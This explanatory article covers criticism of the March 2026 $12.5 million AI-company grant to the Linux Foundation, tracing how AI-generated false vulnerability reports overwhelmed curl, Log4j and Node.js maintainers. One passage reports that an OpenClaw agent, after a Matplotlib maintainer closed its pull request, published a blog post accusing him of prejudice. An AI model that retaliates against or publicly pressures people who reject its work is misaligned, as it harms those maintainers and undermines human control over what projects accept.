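# Criticism of AI companies' $12.5 million grant to the Linux Foundation for open source security (March 2026)

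## How AI-generated security reports overwhelmed maintainers, 2025 to early March 2026

Open source software has code that anyone may read, use and change. Much of the internet depends on it, and volunteers maintain most of it. On 17 March 2026 the Linux Foundation, a non-profit organisation that hosts many open source projects, announced $12.5 million in grants for open source security. The money came from Anthropic, AWS, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. It's FOSS reported in *AI Companies Put $12.5M Into Open Source Security* that the grants were meant to help volunteers who could not keep up with the security problems that AI tools were reporting to them. Critics replied that the funders had helped cause the flood of reports, that the grant was public relations, and that the sum was tiny compared with what investors put into AI.

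By March 2026, AI-generated security reports had been flooding maintainers for more than a year. Most accounts start with curl, a small program and code library that moves data across the internet. It is used in phones, cars, games consoles and servers, and its creator and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimates that it has up to 30 billion installations. Stenberg has published unusually good records for years, so curl is the one case where outsiders can check the claims against counts.

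### From arrival to fix or rejection

A maintainer, often an unpaid volunteer, reviews the changes and reports that others send to an open source project. Most projects have a single maintainer and many are spare-time hobbies, according to the slides for Stenberg's 2026 talk *Open Source Security in spite of AI* at FOSDEM, a yearly open source conference in Brussels. By comparison, curl is well staffed, with one full-time employee and a security team of seven.

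In a security report, someone tells a project that its code has a flaw an attacker could exploit. At curl, the sender files the report on HackerOne, a commercial platform for such reports. At first, only the sender and the security team can read it, because a public description of a real flaw would help attackers before a fix exists. According to curl's *Reporting vulnerabilities*, a member of the team acknowledges the report, and the team investigates, then either accepts the claim or writes back to explain the rejection.

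Most of the work is investigation, which maintainers call triage. They check whether a report is real, how serious it is and who should fix it. In *curl bug-bounty stats*, a review of the first five and a half years of the project's reward scheme, Stenberg described reading up on protocol details, reading the code, building test versions to reproduce the fault, and exchanging messages with the sender. Agreeing on the severity is about as hard, since senders usually rate their finding several degrees higher than the team does. The team typically sent a first reply within an hour, but when a flaw was real, it typically needed 36 hours to be confident of that.

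If a report is confirmed, the team writes a fix and a public advisory that describes the flaw and lists the affected versions. It also assigns a CVE number, the identifier the industry uses to track a vulnerability. Under curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the team keeps the fix for a serious flaw private until shortly before the release that contains it. Afterwards, the project publishes the original report. It also publishes the reports it rejects.

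An early false report went through the first half of this process in a single day. Stenberg described it in *The I in LLM stands for intelligence*, published in January 2024. On the morning of 28 December 2023, a HackerOne user with a decent reputation score reported a buffer overflow, a fault in which a program writes more data to a block of memory than the block can hold. The report was in proper English, gave details and proposed a fix. Stenberg sent the standard acknowledgement and opened the code. Nineteen minutes later, he had read the passage three times without finding an overflow, and he asked the sender where it was. The sender answered several rounds of questions with more invented details. By the afternoon, Stenberg had closed the report as not applicable. He could not prove that a chatbot had written the replies, though they showed several signs of it.

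That report did little harm, partly because it concerned experimental code that the reward scheme did not cover, so Stenberg could take it calmly. Security reports normally take priority over all other work on the project. A developer who is fixing a bug that annoys thousands of users puts it aside, and if the report turns out to be false, the time spent on it has neither fixed the bug nor made curl more secure.

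### Why a false report is cheap to send and expensive to refute

For years before chatbots, people ran automatic scanners over curl's code or website and sent in whatever the scanners flagged, hoping for a reward. Stenberg did not mind much, because the worst reports were the quickest to dismiss, usually within a few minutes. Finding something that looked like a real flaw took time and some knowledge, which limited the number of convincing reports.

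A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, removes that effort. The sender pastes in some code and asks for a security problem, and the model produces a report with technical vocabulary, a severity rating and sample attack code, whether or not the problem exists. One sender to curl forgot to delete the part of the prompt that read "and make it sound alarming", according to Slashdot's *Curl Battles Wave of AI-Generated False Vulnerability Reports*. Developers use the term "AI slop" for material that looks competent but is wrong or useless. Seth Larson, who triages security reports for open source projects, said in December 2024 that the reports look legitimate at first glance, so somebody has to spend time refuting them, according to ITPro's *AI 'slop security reports' are driving open source maintainers mad*.

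On 4 May 2025, a HackerOne user, evilginx, sent curl a polished but fabricated report, *HTTP/3 Stream Dependency Cycle Exploit*. It claimed that a malicious server could use HTTP/3, the newest version of the protocol that carries web pages, to corrupt curl's memory and perhaps run its own code on the victim's machine. The report included a modified server, a launch script, the output of a debugger (a tool for inspecting a program as it runs) at the moment of the crash, and the contents of the processor's registers. The function in which the crash supposedly happened did not exist in curl, the debugger session was invented, and no crash occurred. Stenberg told his FOSDEM audience that he had wasted far too much time on the report, according to *Leading items* (2026) from LWN, a Linux news site.

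Stenberg had estimated that kind of waste the summer before, in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025). He wrote that each report to curl occupies three or four members of the security team for perhaps half an hour each, sometimes as long as three hours, which adds up to between 1.5 and 12 hours of skilled work. Eight reports had come in during the previous week, so the team may have spent 12 to 96 hours on them. Stenberg works on curl full time and could absorb some of this, but some of his colleagues have only about three hours a week for the project, which one bad report can use up.

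Bug bounties, programmes that pay people for reporting real security flaws, made the imbalance worse. Curl's paid $500 for a low-severity flaw and up to $10,000 for a critical one, and a rejected report lost the sender only some reputation points on HackerOne. Suppose, for illustration, that only one machine-written report in a hundred identifies a real low-severity flaw. Someone who sends a hundred reports then earns $500 for perhaps an afternoon of copying and pasting. Because sending another report takes minutes and improving one by careful study takes days, anyone who only wants the money does better to send many. *AI Slop and the Software Commons* (Baltes et al., 2026), a study of how developers discuss the problem, likewise concluded that bounties create a monetary incentive to submit as many AI-generated reports as possible.

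Greed does not explain all of these reports. Stenberg has said repeatedly that many senders sincerely believe they have found a vulnerability because they trust what the chatbot told them. At FOSDEM, an audience member described a 600% increase in such reports at a project that had never offered a bounty.

### The curl bounty, April 2019 to January 2026

Curl, a program that almost everyone uses, opened its bug bounty in April 2019. Stenberg has described the bounty as a success for most of its life. By July 2025 it had paid a little over $90,000 for reports of 81 genuine vulnerabilities.

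Press accounts of what happened next usually state that the share of valid reports, meaning those that describe a real flaw, fell from about 15% to under 5%. Stenberg's running totals match the 15% figure almost exactly. The third row of the table comes from his short post *Updated bug bounty stats, six years in* (2025).

| Reports since April 2019, counted in | Reports | Real vulnerabilities | Share |
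|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 415 | 64 | 15.4% |
| Late 2024 | 477 | 73 | 15.3% |
| April 2025 | 520 | 78 | 15.0% |

The share of reports that were real has dropped recently, though the running totals obscure this. Between the second count and the third, 43 reports arrived and five were real, which is under 12%. By early July 2025 the share for that year alone was about 5%. In March 2026 Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* attributed to Stenberg an estimate of fewer than 5% for all of 2025. At FOSDEM he put it at one in 20 or one in 30, compared with one in six in the past. Curl published nine CVEs in 2025 and received 181 reports on HackerOne, which also gives roughly 5%, though some flaws reach the project by other routes and some are published the year after they are reported. A figure of "about 5%" is therefore safe, and "under 5%" is probably also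 right, depending on how one counts.

The number of reports curl received also rose, from 86 in 2024 to 181 in 2025, according to Stenberg's newsletter *Daniel's week* of 2 January 2026. If 15% of the 2024 reports were real, curl got about 13 vulnerabilities and 73 other reports that year. In 2025, at 5%, it got about nine vulnerabilities, roughly a third fewer, and 172 other reports, more than twice as many.

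The share of these reports that was AI slop is much less certain than the headlines suggest. Up to April 2025, the team had marked only 11 of 520 reports as AI slop. In July, Stenberg put the share for the year at about 20%. He said "human slop" had also increased, meaning poor reports that the team could not attribute to a chatbot, even if it suspected one. His public list, *AI slop security reports submitted to curl*, had 36 entries in late November. By February 2026, he estimated that between 30% and 70% of submissions were AI slop and said the exact rate was hard to assess. Some of the remaining reports described ordinary bugs that were worth fixing but that no attacker could use, so the 95% invalid rate is not the rate of AI slop. The record does support the claims that the number of reports doubled, that their average quality collapsed, and that chatbots account for a large part of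 this, though nobody can measure exactly how much.

Stenberg tried gentler measures first. In May 2025, just after the HTTP/3 report, he announced that every sender must state whether they had used AI, and that curl would instantly ban anyone who sent slop. Stenberg wrote in the announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his site, that the project had still not seen one valid report made with AI help. Three or four senders answered honestly, but after that nobody admitted to using AI. Banned users could open a new account the next day. Stenberg considered charging a refundable fee for each report, but he thought it hostile for a project that wants to hear from everyone, and curl had no way to handle the payments.

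He also began ridiculing the worst reports in public, which worked to some degree, though he was not entirely comfortable with it. In *Daniel's week* of 16 January 2026, he described a long exchange with a sender who accused him of ruining their professional life. He thought the accusation was exaggerated, since people knew the sender only by an alias, but he conceded that the sender might be a teenager who had made one mistake.

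Meanwhile, reports began arriving faster. Seven came in one week of November 2025. Twelve came in the week before Christmas, and the team confirmed none. Stenberg wrote in *Daniel's week* of 20 December 2025 that he felt as though he had done nothing else that week. Nine more followed over Christmas, and one was real. The longest was 736 lines, according to *Daniel's week* of 27 December 2025. In mid-January, seven arrived within sixteen hours. Several described actual bugs, so the team could not dismiss them, but none was a vulnerability.

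Stenberg wrote that the slop takes "a serious mental toll" and described the lost time and energy as "hampering our will to live". His FOSDEM slides list damage to sleep and mental health, and less activity in the rest of the project. They also list a danger that should worry curl's users more, which is that tired people who have rejected nineteen false reports may reject a twentieth that is real.

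On 26 January 2026 he announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* that the program would close at the end of the month. The project's notice, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, said a bounty gives people "too strong incentives" to make up problems in bad faith. The team hoped people would keep reporting real flaws without pay.

At first it was unclear whether the closure had worked. On 4 February Stenberg wrote that the early data suggested it "may not make much difference". Three weeks later, in *curl security moves again* (2026), he reported that the inflow had "dried out substantially". But curl had also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, when it ended the rewards, and he suspected that some senders had not found the new address. On GitHub, the team could not publish rejected reports or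 label slop as such. On 1 March curl returned to HackerOne, still without rewards. The slop did not come back, but by late April, when Stenberg published *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), the team was burdened by a record volume of mostly accurate reports.

### Log4j, Node.js and others

Two other projects saw the same jump in the same winter, so it was not unique to curl, which might attract more bogus reports than most projects because it is famous.

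Log4j is a component that Java programs use to log their activity. Several volunteers maintain it, and its bug bounty on the platform YesWeHack offers between €100 and €10,000, according to YesWeHack's *Apache Log4j* page. The project received 32 reports from July 2024 to November 2025, about two a month, and three of them led to published vulnerabilities. It then received 17 in December, 20 in January and 13 in February. Karwasz, one of the maintainers, gave these figures in *Addressing AI-slop in security reports*. He judged that the recent submissions were overwhelmingly AI-generated and that perhaps one in twenty pointed to even a minor real issue. Users filed only about 20 ordinary bug reports over the same three months. Outsiders had noticed that the project's public activity was slowing down, which happened because its volunteers were busy with private reports. Karwasz kept the bounty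 but decided to spend no more than a fifth of his Log4j time on security reports. He would quickly sort them into serious and questionable, and the questionable ones might wait for weeks or months.

Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs outside the browser, instead restricted who could submit reports. It normally gets six or seven a month. Between 15 December 2025 and 15 January 2026 it got more than 30, compared with three in the same period a year earlier, according to *AI is stress-testing open source security* by the OpenJS Foundation, the non-profit that hosts the project. *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026) announced that anyone with a Signal below 1.0 could no longer file through the HackerOne platform. Signal is HackerOne's score for the quality of a person's past reports. At first, newcomers without a score could still send a few reports, but on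 19 February the project blocked them too and asked them to get in touch through its chat channel. The rule suits the problem well because people can't get around it by opening a new account, but it also makes it harder for first-time researchers to report real vulnerabilities.

Other projects took milder or harsher measures. Since the summer of 2025, Django, a toolkit for building websites, had required people reporting flaws to disclose their AI tools, verify the flaw themselves and leave out fabricated code, under rules quoted by Willison (2025). Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing software, ended its bug bounty program in April 2026 because of low-effort AI reports. ph00lt0, who received the project's email about the decision, posted it under the title *Nextcloud stops bug bounty program due to increase of low-effort AI-generated reports*.

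In early 2026, almost every report that Django's security team received was a variation on an earlier vulnerability. The reports were technically plausible, but the issues they described were only sometimes worth fixing. A maintainer cannot reject such a report by showing that a function does not exist. The team has to decide how far an earlier precedent should apply, which takes judgement as well as time.

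### What a hundred reports cost

The most widely circulated estimates just before the grant came from Christopher Robinson, chief technology officer of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), a cross-industry body within the Linux Foundation. In an Axios article of 10 March 2026, he said that popular projects used to get two or three reports a week and less popular ones about one a month. Now some projects were getting hundreds at once, and each report could take a maintainer two to eight unplanned hours. Axios partly blamed OpenClaw, free software that lets a person run an AI agent with little supervision, including to look for flaws and submit reports. Robinson said many senders could no longer answer follow-up questions about their own findings.

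These are one informed person's estimates, and Robinson was not disinterested, because OpenSSF became one of the two managers of the grant money a week later. The estimate of two to eight hours is consistent with Stenberg's description of curl, which implies a range of 1.5 to 12. The old rate of two or three reports a week is plausible for the busiest projects and high for the rest: curl averaged about six a month in its first years, Node.js six or seven, and Log4j two. The claim of "hundreds at one time" is harder to corroborate. Robinson named no project, and the highest recorded counts were twelve in a week at curl, 20 in a month at Log4j and a little over 30 in a month at Node.js. Some project may well have received hundreds at once that winter, but this was not common even among projects that made the news.

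Based on these figures, triaging a hundred reports at two to eight hours each takes 200 to 800 hours. If 5% are valid, that is 40 to 160 hours for each real flaw. At the old share of 15%, it would have been about 13 to 53 hours, so the fall to 5% triples the time per flaw even if the number of reports stays the same. A volunteer with three hours a week would need well over a year to complete 200 hours of triage, which doesn't include writing any fixes.

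The calculation assumes that every report takes the same time, which is too pessimistic if many are obviously bad. If maintainers can dismiss half of the hundred in six minutes each, the total falls to between 105 and 405 hours, or 21 to 81 hours for each real flaw. That is still a heavy load, and it grows each time a chatbot makes a false report convincing enough to take hours to dismiss instead of six minutes.

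### Security reports and pull requests

Coverage of the flood of security reports often mixes in a separate complaint about pull requests, which are proposed code changes sent to a project. Maintainers have also been getting many poor pull requests from AI tools. In both cases, according to *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026), contributing takes less effort and the work of checking quality shifts to the maintainers.

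The best-known incident of early 2026 began on 10 February, when an OpenClaw agent opened a pull request proposing a performance improvement to Matplotlib, a library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer, closed it because the project did not accept submissions from AI agents, and the agent's account then published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. Nobody has established how much of this a person directed. The incident involved no security flaw, real or invented, but Axios included it in its article on security reports, and Geerling (2026) grouped it with the end of curl's bounty and the poor pull requests to his own projects in *AI is destroying Open Source, and it's not even good yet*.

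Maintainers can reject a doubtful pull request more safely than a doubtful security report. A pull request is usually public and can wait, and closing it unread loses an improvement at worst. Accepting a bad one is the greater risk. But if a maintainer turns away a valid security report, the flaw stays in software that people are using, and whoever found it, or anyone else who looks, can exploit it. That is why the reports in Karwasz's questionable pile still get read eventually, and why Node.js left the people it had locked out another way to get in touch. GitHub now lets projects turn off pull requests altogether, but projects that do so still have to read their security reports.

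## The grant of 17 March 2026 and how its funders described the problem

A week after Robinson's estimates appeared in Axios, the Linux Foundation announced the $12.5 million grant in a press release. Two bodies within the foundation would manage it: OpenSSF and Alpha-Omega, a project that makes grants for open source security. The Linux Foundation (2026) wrote that maintainers faced an unprecedented influx of security findings and lacked the resources and tools to triage and fix them. OpenSSF and Alpha-Omega would work directly with maintainers to make new AI security tools practical and fit them into each project's existing workflow.

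### Seven names, five companies

Microsoft owns GitHub, and Google DeepMind is part of Google, so the seven names on the grant represent five corporate groups. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, counted the same way, listing only itself, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Two Google vice-presidents, Kotsovinos and Flynn (2026), also wrote "Microsoft/GitHub" as a single entry in *Our latest investment in open source security for the AI era*.

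Only AWS disclosed its own share in March. Stormy Peters, its head of open source strategy and marketing, said in the press release that the company was putting an additional $2.5 million into Alpha-Omega. That is a fifth of the $12.5 million total, so the five groups may have paid equal shares, though none said so. Microsoft and Google each gave Alpha-Omega the same amount in an earlier round in 2023, according to the Linux Foundation's *OpenSSF welcomes new members veteran cybersecurity expert as general manager*.

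The $2.5 million figure came up again on 7 April 2026, in connection with Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gives selected organisations a new model for defensive security work. In *Introducing Project Glasswing*, the foundation's chief executive, Zemlin (2026), wrote that Anthropic's commitments included that amount for Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF. He did not say whether this was Anthropic's share of the March grant or a second donation, so anyone adding up Anthropic's gifts risks counting the same money twice.

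Alongside the grant, GitHub announced a separate $5.5 million "in Azure credits and funding" for its own Secure Open Source Fund, in *Investing in the people shaping open source and securing the future together*. Part of that sum is credit for Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, but GitHub did not say how much. In the fund's next round, each project would receive $10,000, $100,000 in Azure credits, a subscription to GitHub's coding assistant and three weeks of security training. GitHub also promised to improve its private reporting feature so that low-quality reports burden maintainers less, which matches the curl and Log4j teams' complaints more closely than most of what the press release offered.

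### What the money was for

Alpha-Omega's *Scaling Open Source Security with AI* gives the most specific account of the plans and lists three objectives. The first was to help critical projects use AI to find and fix exploitable flaws quickly. The second was to have at least 10,000 critical projects using advanced AI security tools before attackers could easily get the same capabilities. The third was to make at least 100,000 maintainers aware of such tools and able to use them, through workshops, conference talks and free guidance.

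All three objectives concern maintainers using AI on their own code. None covers rejecting other people's false reports, which had occupied the curl and Log4j maintainers over the winter. Alpha-Omega did mention AI slop, but as something to minimise in the tools it would introduce.

OpenSSF (2026), the other manager, put triage first, writing that the funding would help overworked maintainers with the "triage and processing" of the AI-generated reports they were already receiving. AWS likewise expected the money to pay for tools that filter out low-quality submissions. In its March newsletter, OpenSSF added another aim, the security of "the AI ecosystem", which neither manager had mentioned on the day of the announcement.

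Finding flaws and sorting reports can overlap. If a tool finds a flaw first, the maintainer does not have to handle an outside report of it, and a tool that can reproduce crashes can also show that a reported crash does not happen. But a better scanner does little for a volunteer with twenty false reports to read unless it also checks incoming reports. How the managers divided the money between the two aims would therefore matter a good deal to the people the grant was meant to help.

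### What the foundation and the managers left out

None of them published that division. The announcement gave no budget for the two managers or for salaries, tools and training. It also gave no deadline for the funders to pay and no period for the managers to spend the money. Kotsovinos and Flynn spoke of "pledging" the sum and GitHub called it a "combined commitment", so it is unclear whether the foundation had already received it.

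The managers' own posts fill few of these gaps. Alpha-Omega set numerical targets of 10,000 projects and 100,000 maintainers but gave no dates, and it would be hard to count the maintainers who are "aware of" a tool and able to adopt it. The closest it came to a deadline was its aim to equip projects before attackers have the same capabilities. On the same day, AWS wrote that potential attackers already "have equal access to powerful AI models". Alpha-Omega probably meant stronger models that were not yet on general release, but it did not say so.

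Both managers said, in almost identical words, that they would judge the programme by whether maintainers could use AI to reduce risk and fix serious vulnerabilities faster, not by how much AI they introduced into open source. The standard is sensible, but neither manager named a measure, such as hours spent on triage or the time from report to fix, or recorded where projects stood at the start.

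Alpha-Omega has general rules for choosing projects, but it did not say whether they would apply to this grant. Under its *How to Apply*, a project must have an approved open source licence and explain why its software is critical. Alpha-Omega also gives heavy weight to the expected effect on security. Projects apply in the first month of a quarter, work out a proposal with Alpha-Omega's staff in the second, and get a decision and, if successful, the money in the third. Recipients report publicly every month, and future funding depends on "meaningful progress", but the agreements "will not be heavy with timelines and specific outcomes".

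Light agreements suit volunteers, who might otherwise spend much of a grant on paperwork, but make it harder for outsiders to compare what a project did with what it promised. The quarterly calendar replaced a rolling process that, Alpha-Omega conceded in an undated post, often led to unpredictable review times and an uneven distribution of funds. Because the post is undated, the older process may still have applied in March 2026. OpenSSF's notes on Alpha-Omega's public meetings show that the team was planning a quarterly model in December 2023.

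The announcement did not name the people who would choose the recipients either. AWS wrote that Alpha-Omega lets the investing companies work with maintainers and others to direct funds to the most critical projects, which suggests that the funders have a say. An older description by Alpha-Omega lists six core team members, four of whom worked for Microsoft, Google or AWS. This is not surprising, since these companies employ many open source security experts, but it means that the funders had not always left the spending to an independent body.

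### Alpha-Omega's record before the grant

Alpha-Omega began work in 2022 with money from Microsoft and Google. By March 2026 it had made over 70 grants totaling more than $20 million, according to the Linux Foundation, or a little under $300,000 each on average. At that size, $12.5 million would pay for about 44 more. To reach 10,000 projects, Alpha-Omega would need tools or services that many projects can share.

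The target of 10,000 projects predates the flood of reports. Alpha-Omega originally had two parts. According to OpenSSF, "Alpha" worked closely with the maintainers of the most critical projects, while "Omega" was to run automated security analysis on at least 10,000 widely used projects and advise their maintainers on fixes. For comparison, the Linux Foundation supports over 1,300 projects, according to IT Brew's *Linux Foundation gets funding boost from Big Tech* (2026).

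In March 2023, people working on Omega discussed finding a mistake that hundreds of programs shared and sending each project an automatically generated fix. Some developers worried that these proposals would overwhelm them like spam, according to OpenSSF's meeting notes. David Wheeler of the Linux Foundation suggested that people review the first proposals by hand and that the team send the rest in stages, limiting how many went out at once. The people who later sent chatbot reports to curl did not limit them in this way.

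Most of Alpha-Omega's recent money has gone to established organisations. Alpha-Omega says it spent over $7 million in 2025. About half paid for security engineers at major open source foundations. Another $1.75 million went to package registries, the services from which developers download code libraries, and $1.25 million paid for more than 60 security audits. The new grant was worth less than two years of spending at the 2025 rate. OpenSSF gave a lower figure for 2025, $5.8 million across 14 projects. The two figures may be compatible, because the difference is close to the cost of the audits, which OpenSSF mentioned without giving a price.

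AWS credited the 2025 funding with several results. The Python Software Foundation improved malware detection on its package registry, Node.js fixed two high-severity vulnerabilities, and the FreeBSD Foundation moved its operating system to a version of the encryption library OpenSSL supported until 2030. AWS was a funder and chose these examples, but they are specific enough for others to check.

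There is less evidence of how well Alpha-Omega can help with a flood of reports. Node.js had Alpha-Omega's support and still had to restrict who could send reports in early 2026. It had also been getting unusable reports for years. In November 2022, before ChatGPT was released, a Node.js representative told an Alpha-Omega meeting that the project closed 35% of researchers' reports as not applicable, according to OpenSSF's notes. Many researchers did not understand which kinds of attack Node.js is supposed to resist. The project had responded by publishing a threat model, a document that explains this, and that kind of help costs little and does not require AI.

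### How the funders explained the flood

In the press release, the Linux Foundation wrote that "automated systems" had generated many of the findings, but did not say who made or ran those systems. The word "findings" suggests real flaws, and neither the foundation nor the funders mentioned false reports in the release. A reader who did not know about the false reports curl had received that winter could have concluded that maintainers were struggling only because AI had become so good at finding vulnerabilities.

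Axios reported the week before the grant that Anthropic's model Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 previously unknown vulnerabilities in open source libraries during initial testing, and that Anthropic and OpenAI had both launched automated code security products within the previous month. The two companies' security chiefs did not mention AI-generated reports in their statements for the press release. Vitaly Gudanets of Anthropic spoke of giving maintainers the means to "address threats at scale", and Dane Stuckey of OpenAI spoke of a critical moment for global cybersecurity. Quotes in press releases are short and usually bland, so the omission does not show that either company denied having a part in the problem.

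Google and Microsoft mentioned AI only as a general force. Mark Russinovich of Microsoft said that it was accelerating both software development and the discovery of vulnerabilities. Kotsovinos and Flynn wrote of "a flood of AI-generated findings", then recommended Big Sleep and CodeMender, Google DeepMind's tools for finding and fixing flaws. GitHub described a surge of automated pull requests and security reports, few of them worth maintainers' attention, which was closer to what maintainers had been describing. It said it was focused on helping maintainers triage and fix problems as well as on finding more of them.

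AWS was the most direct about AI's role in the problem. Peters said in the release that "the same advanced models creating these challenges can also solve them" with better tools and automation. AWS's longer post used the term "AI slop", acknowledged that many reports were of very low quality, and predicted that the problem would grow as more advanced models came out. But AWS blamed models in general, and no funder said that people had used its own products to write false reports. The post also promoted several of Amazon's AI products, which is relevant to the critics' charge that the grant was public relations.

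AWS argued that projects need to respond quickly whether AI is finding real vulnerabilities or producing slop. AWS is right about the urgency, because a maintainer has to read a report to know which kind it is. After that, only real vulnerabilities need to be fixed. Better filters would have helped most with the reports curl was getting in January 2026, but they do little for a project whose reports are mostly correct.

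Greg Kroah-Hartman helps maintain the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system, which the Linux Foundation counts among its own projects. He said in the release that "grant funding alone is not going to help solve the problem" that AI tools were causing for open source security teams, but that OpenSSF had the resources to help many projects with triage. His point was that money has to come with people who can do the work. OpenSSF said more mildly in its own post that grant funding was "not the sole solution", and it too described the problems as ones that "AI tools are causing today".

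## What the critics said in March 2026

Journalists covering the grant quoted Kroah-Hartman's remark that money alone would not solve the problem. Sourav Rudra included it in his It's FOSS article on 19 March, and ADMIN Magazine's *Linux Foundation Announces New Funding to Bolster Open Source Security* repeated it eight days later. The remark helped critics because Kroah-Hartman is a fellow of the Linux Foundation, and the foundation's own press release included his statement blaming AI tools for the problem alongside statements from companies that make them.

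The French technology site Clubic and the Linux news site Tux Machines were among the grant's critics. The three charges concern the cause of the flood, the grant's purpose and its size. Each needs its own evidence, because a company could have helped cause the flood and still have given the money in good faith, and a grant made for publicity could still be large enough to meet the need.

### How the press covered the grant

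Some of the trade press stayed close to the announcement. Help Net Security's *Linux Foundation secures $12.5 million to strengthen open source security* repeated the foundation's phrase about an "unprecedented influx of security findings". Techzine attributed a surge in discovered vulnerabilities to "the rise of artificial intelligence", but added that maintainers often could not assess the reports. Neither phrase identifies anyone in particular as the cause.

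ITPro's *Big tech is clamping down on open source ‘AI slop’ reports* was more favorable to the funders, describing their plan as an attempt to eliminate such reports. This description was generous because only part of the plan dealt with incoming reports.

In the title of its post, AWS had presented the grant as a defence of open source "from AI Threats". Rudra's headline on It's FOSS described it as money to fix "a Problem Their Tools Helped Create". Both AWS and Rudra blamed AI, but only Rudra held the donors responsible for the problem.

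Rudra's article is a short news item with some opinion, and its evidence is the story of curl's bug bounty. He described the reports to curl as unresearched submissions that people were "clearly generating with AI". This evidence doesn't fully support the headline, because curl's records show that chatbots wrote many of the reports, but not which companies' chatbots. Rudra also treated all the reports as false, although about one in twenty was real. He called the grant "at least a step in the right direction" and hoped it would set a precedent, but added that the "deep-pocketed AI giants need to do better".

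*AI Slop vs. Open Source*, a news report on the German technology site heise online, made a similar point in passing. It said the funders are "not entirely innocent" because they all offer AI tools themselves. It also said that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had recently allowed people with no IT background to submit pull requests, and that maintainers were often overwhelmed.

That is more specific than anything in Rudra's article, but it concerns a different problem. heise said the grant would help projects cope with AI-generated change requests, whereas the foundation had announced it as a response to security findings. heise then gave the end of curl's bounty as an example and added that curl had later reversed the decision. In fact, curl had returned to HackerOne on 1 March without restoring the rewards. heise therefore had a plausible case that one funder's product was bringing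 maintainers more poor code, but no direct evidence about false security reports. The two problems may well be connected, since a tool that lets a beginner write a patch can also help them write a vulnerability report.

### The people who welcomed the money

In an interview that IT Brew published on 23 March, Kroah-Hartman said the number of AI-generated reports reaching the Linux security team was "quite high overall". He also said "We have real bugs being sent to us now" and that the core Linux team could handle the workload.

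Kroah-Hartman was more worried about smaller teams. He mentioned a list of the 500 most used open source projects, which usually have one to five developers each. "They can use the help," he said. They needed help triaging fixes and assigning CVE numbers, which takes a lot of time. He thought the grant might pay for bug-fixing tools that developers could run on their own machines.

Kroah-Hartman is a fellow at the Linux Foundation, so he is not an independent judge of a grant to it. But his account complicates both the critics' case and the funders'. If most of the reports reaching Linux were real by March, complaints about slop no longer described the whole problem, and a project could badly need money even if it had received no false reports. A project's size and staffing also matter more than most of the coverage suggested, because Linux could handle a volume of reports that would leave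 two developers no time for other work.

IT Brew reported that Mondoo, which sells vulnerability management, counted 5,803 published CVEs for the Linux kernel in 2025, 31% more than the year before and more than for Windows and macOS combined. Attackers had exploited only one of them. The count covers flaws from every source, so it does not show how many AI tools had found. Triage matters even when reports are accurate, because a maintainer with limited time has to work out which of thousands of real flaws attackers are likely to exploit.

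Eli Woodward, an adviser at the threat intelligence company Team Cymru, was more positive. He told IT Brew that funding at this level was "a strong signal" that people now treated open source security as critical infrastructure and not only as a community's responsibility. He also said there were bigger challenges than fixing individual vulnerabilities: projects lacked maintainers' time, organisations did not know which components their software depended on, and nobody continuously monitored the components that many programs share. These points could also support an argument that the grant was much too small.

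### Roy Schestowitz, Tux Machines and Techrights

Roy Schestowitz posts on both Tux Machines and Techrights, a site that publishes attacks on Microsoft, IBM and other large technology companies almost daily. On 2 April 2026 he posted a list of new Techrights articles on Tux Machines, and a 2020 page on Techrights links to an item marked "Crossposted from Tux Machines". The two sites should therefore be counted as one critic of the grant.

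Tux Machines mainly collects links. A typical post has a heading, a line of comment and a few stories from other sites, and the site labels its own writing "original". A hostile heading there is often a comment on another outlet's news, without any reporting by Tux Machines.

Schestowitz has opposed the foundation's corporate funding for years. In September 2019, Techrights (2019) accused the foundation of taking money from the software company VMware for a public relations stunt. The article called the resulting coverage "openwashing", a term for using open source to make a company look good.

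Schestowitz was already making this complaint in 2019. He may be right, but he would very probably have objected to this grant whatever its size and whatever the funders had said about it, so his objection is weak evidence that anything was wrong with this one. His opposition also extends beyond the foundation. At the end of March 2026, Techrights ran a headline complaining that companies pushing "slop" were funding Wikipedia.

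Schestowitz's use of "slop" can also mislead, because he applies it to generative AI in general, not only to its worthless output. For example, a Techrights headline from early April attributed layoffs at Oracle to debt and commercial trouble, "Not Slop". When he accuses somebody of promoting slop, he usually means promoting AI, and the accusation may have nothing to do with false security reports.

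### Responsibility for the flood

Rudra and heise both accused the funders of helping to cause the problem. Convincing false reports used to be rare because they took effort to write, and AI companies sell tools that remove that effort. Critics can argue this without claiming that any funder sent a maintainer a false report or wanted anyone to. When someone pastes code into a paid chatbot and sends the output to a project, the AI company earns a little, the sender may earn a bounty, and the maintainer loses an afternoon. Economists call this kind of harm to someone outside a transaction an externality. On this view, the $12.5 million is part of what the funders owe, and they deserve no more thanks than a factory that pays to clean up a river it has polluted.

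AWS and Kroah-Hartman had both said part of this in the press release, though neither named a company.

The charge that these five groups helped cause the problem is hard to dismiss, but critics have a harder case to prove when they suggest that the groups were the main cause. Senders could have used other companies' models, including free ones that anyone can download and run. The senders also chose to submit reports to maintainers without checking them. How much blame a company bears depends on which models the senders used and whether it could have foreseen and prevented the unchecked reports.

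It also depends on the kind of report. A false report only wastes maintainers' time. An accurate one describes a flaw that was already in the code, so an AI company that helps someone find it gives the maintainer work, but also a chance to fix the flaw before an attacker finds it. IT Brew suggested that "AI-supported coding" also introduces new vulnerabilities. If that is right, the funders' products may be adding flaws to open source as well as helping people report them. But the reports that overwhelmed curl and Log4j that winter are not evidence of this, because most of them did not describe a real vulnerability.

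### The grant as public relations

The bluntest version of this charge came on 12 May, two months after the announcement. In *Jim Zemlin/Linux Foundation Selling Anthropic Slop After Getting Bribed for Slop Marketing*, Schestowitz (2026) accused the foundation of taking money to promote AI. The headline also called the foundation a "Pay-to-Say" marketing company. It did not mention the March grant, but Anthropic was one of the grant's funders, and Zemlin had welcomed Anthropic's Project Glasswing and its money five weeks before the article.

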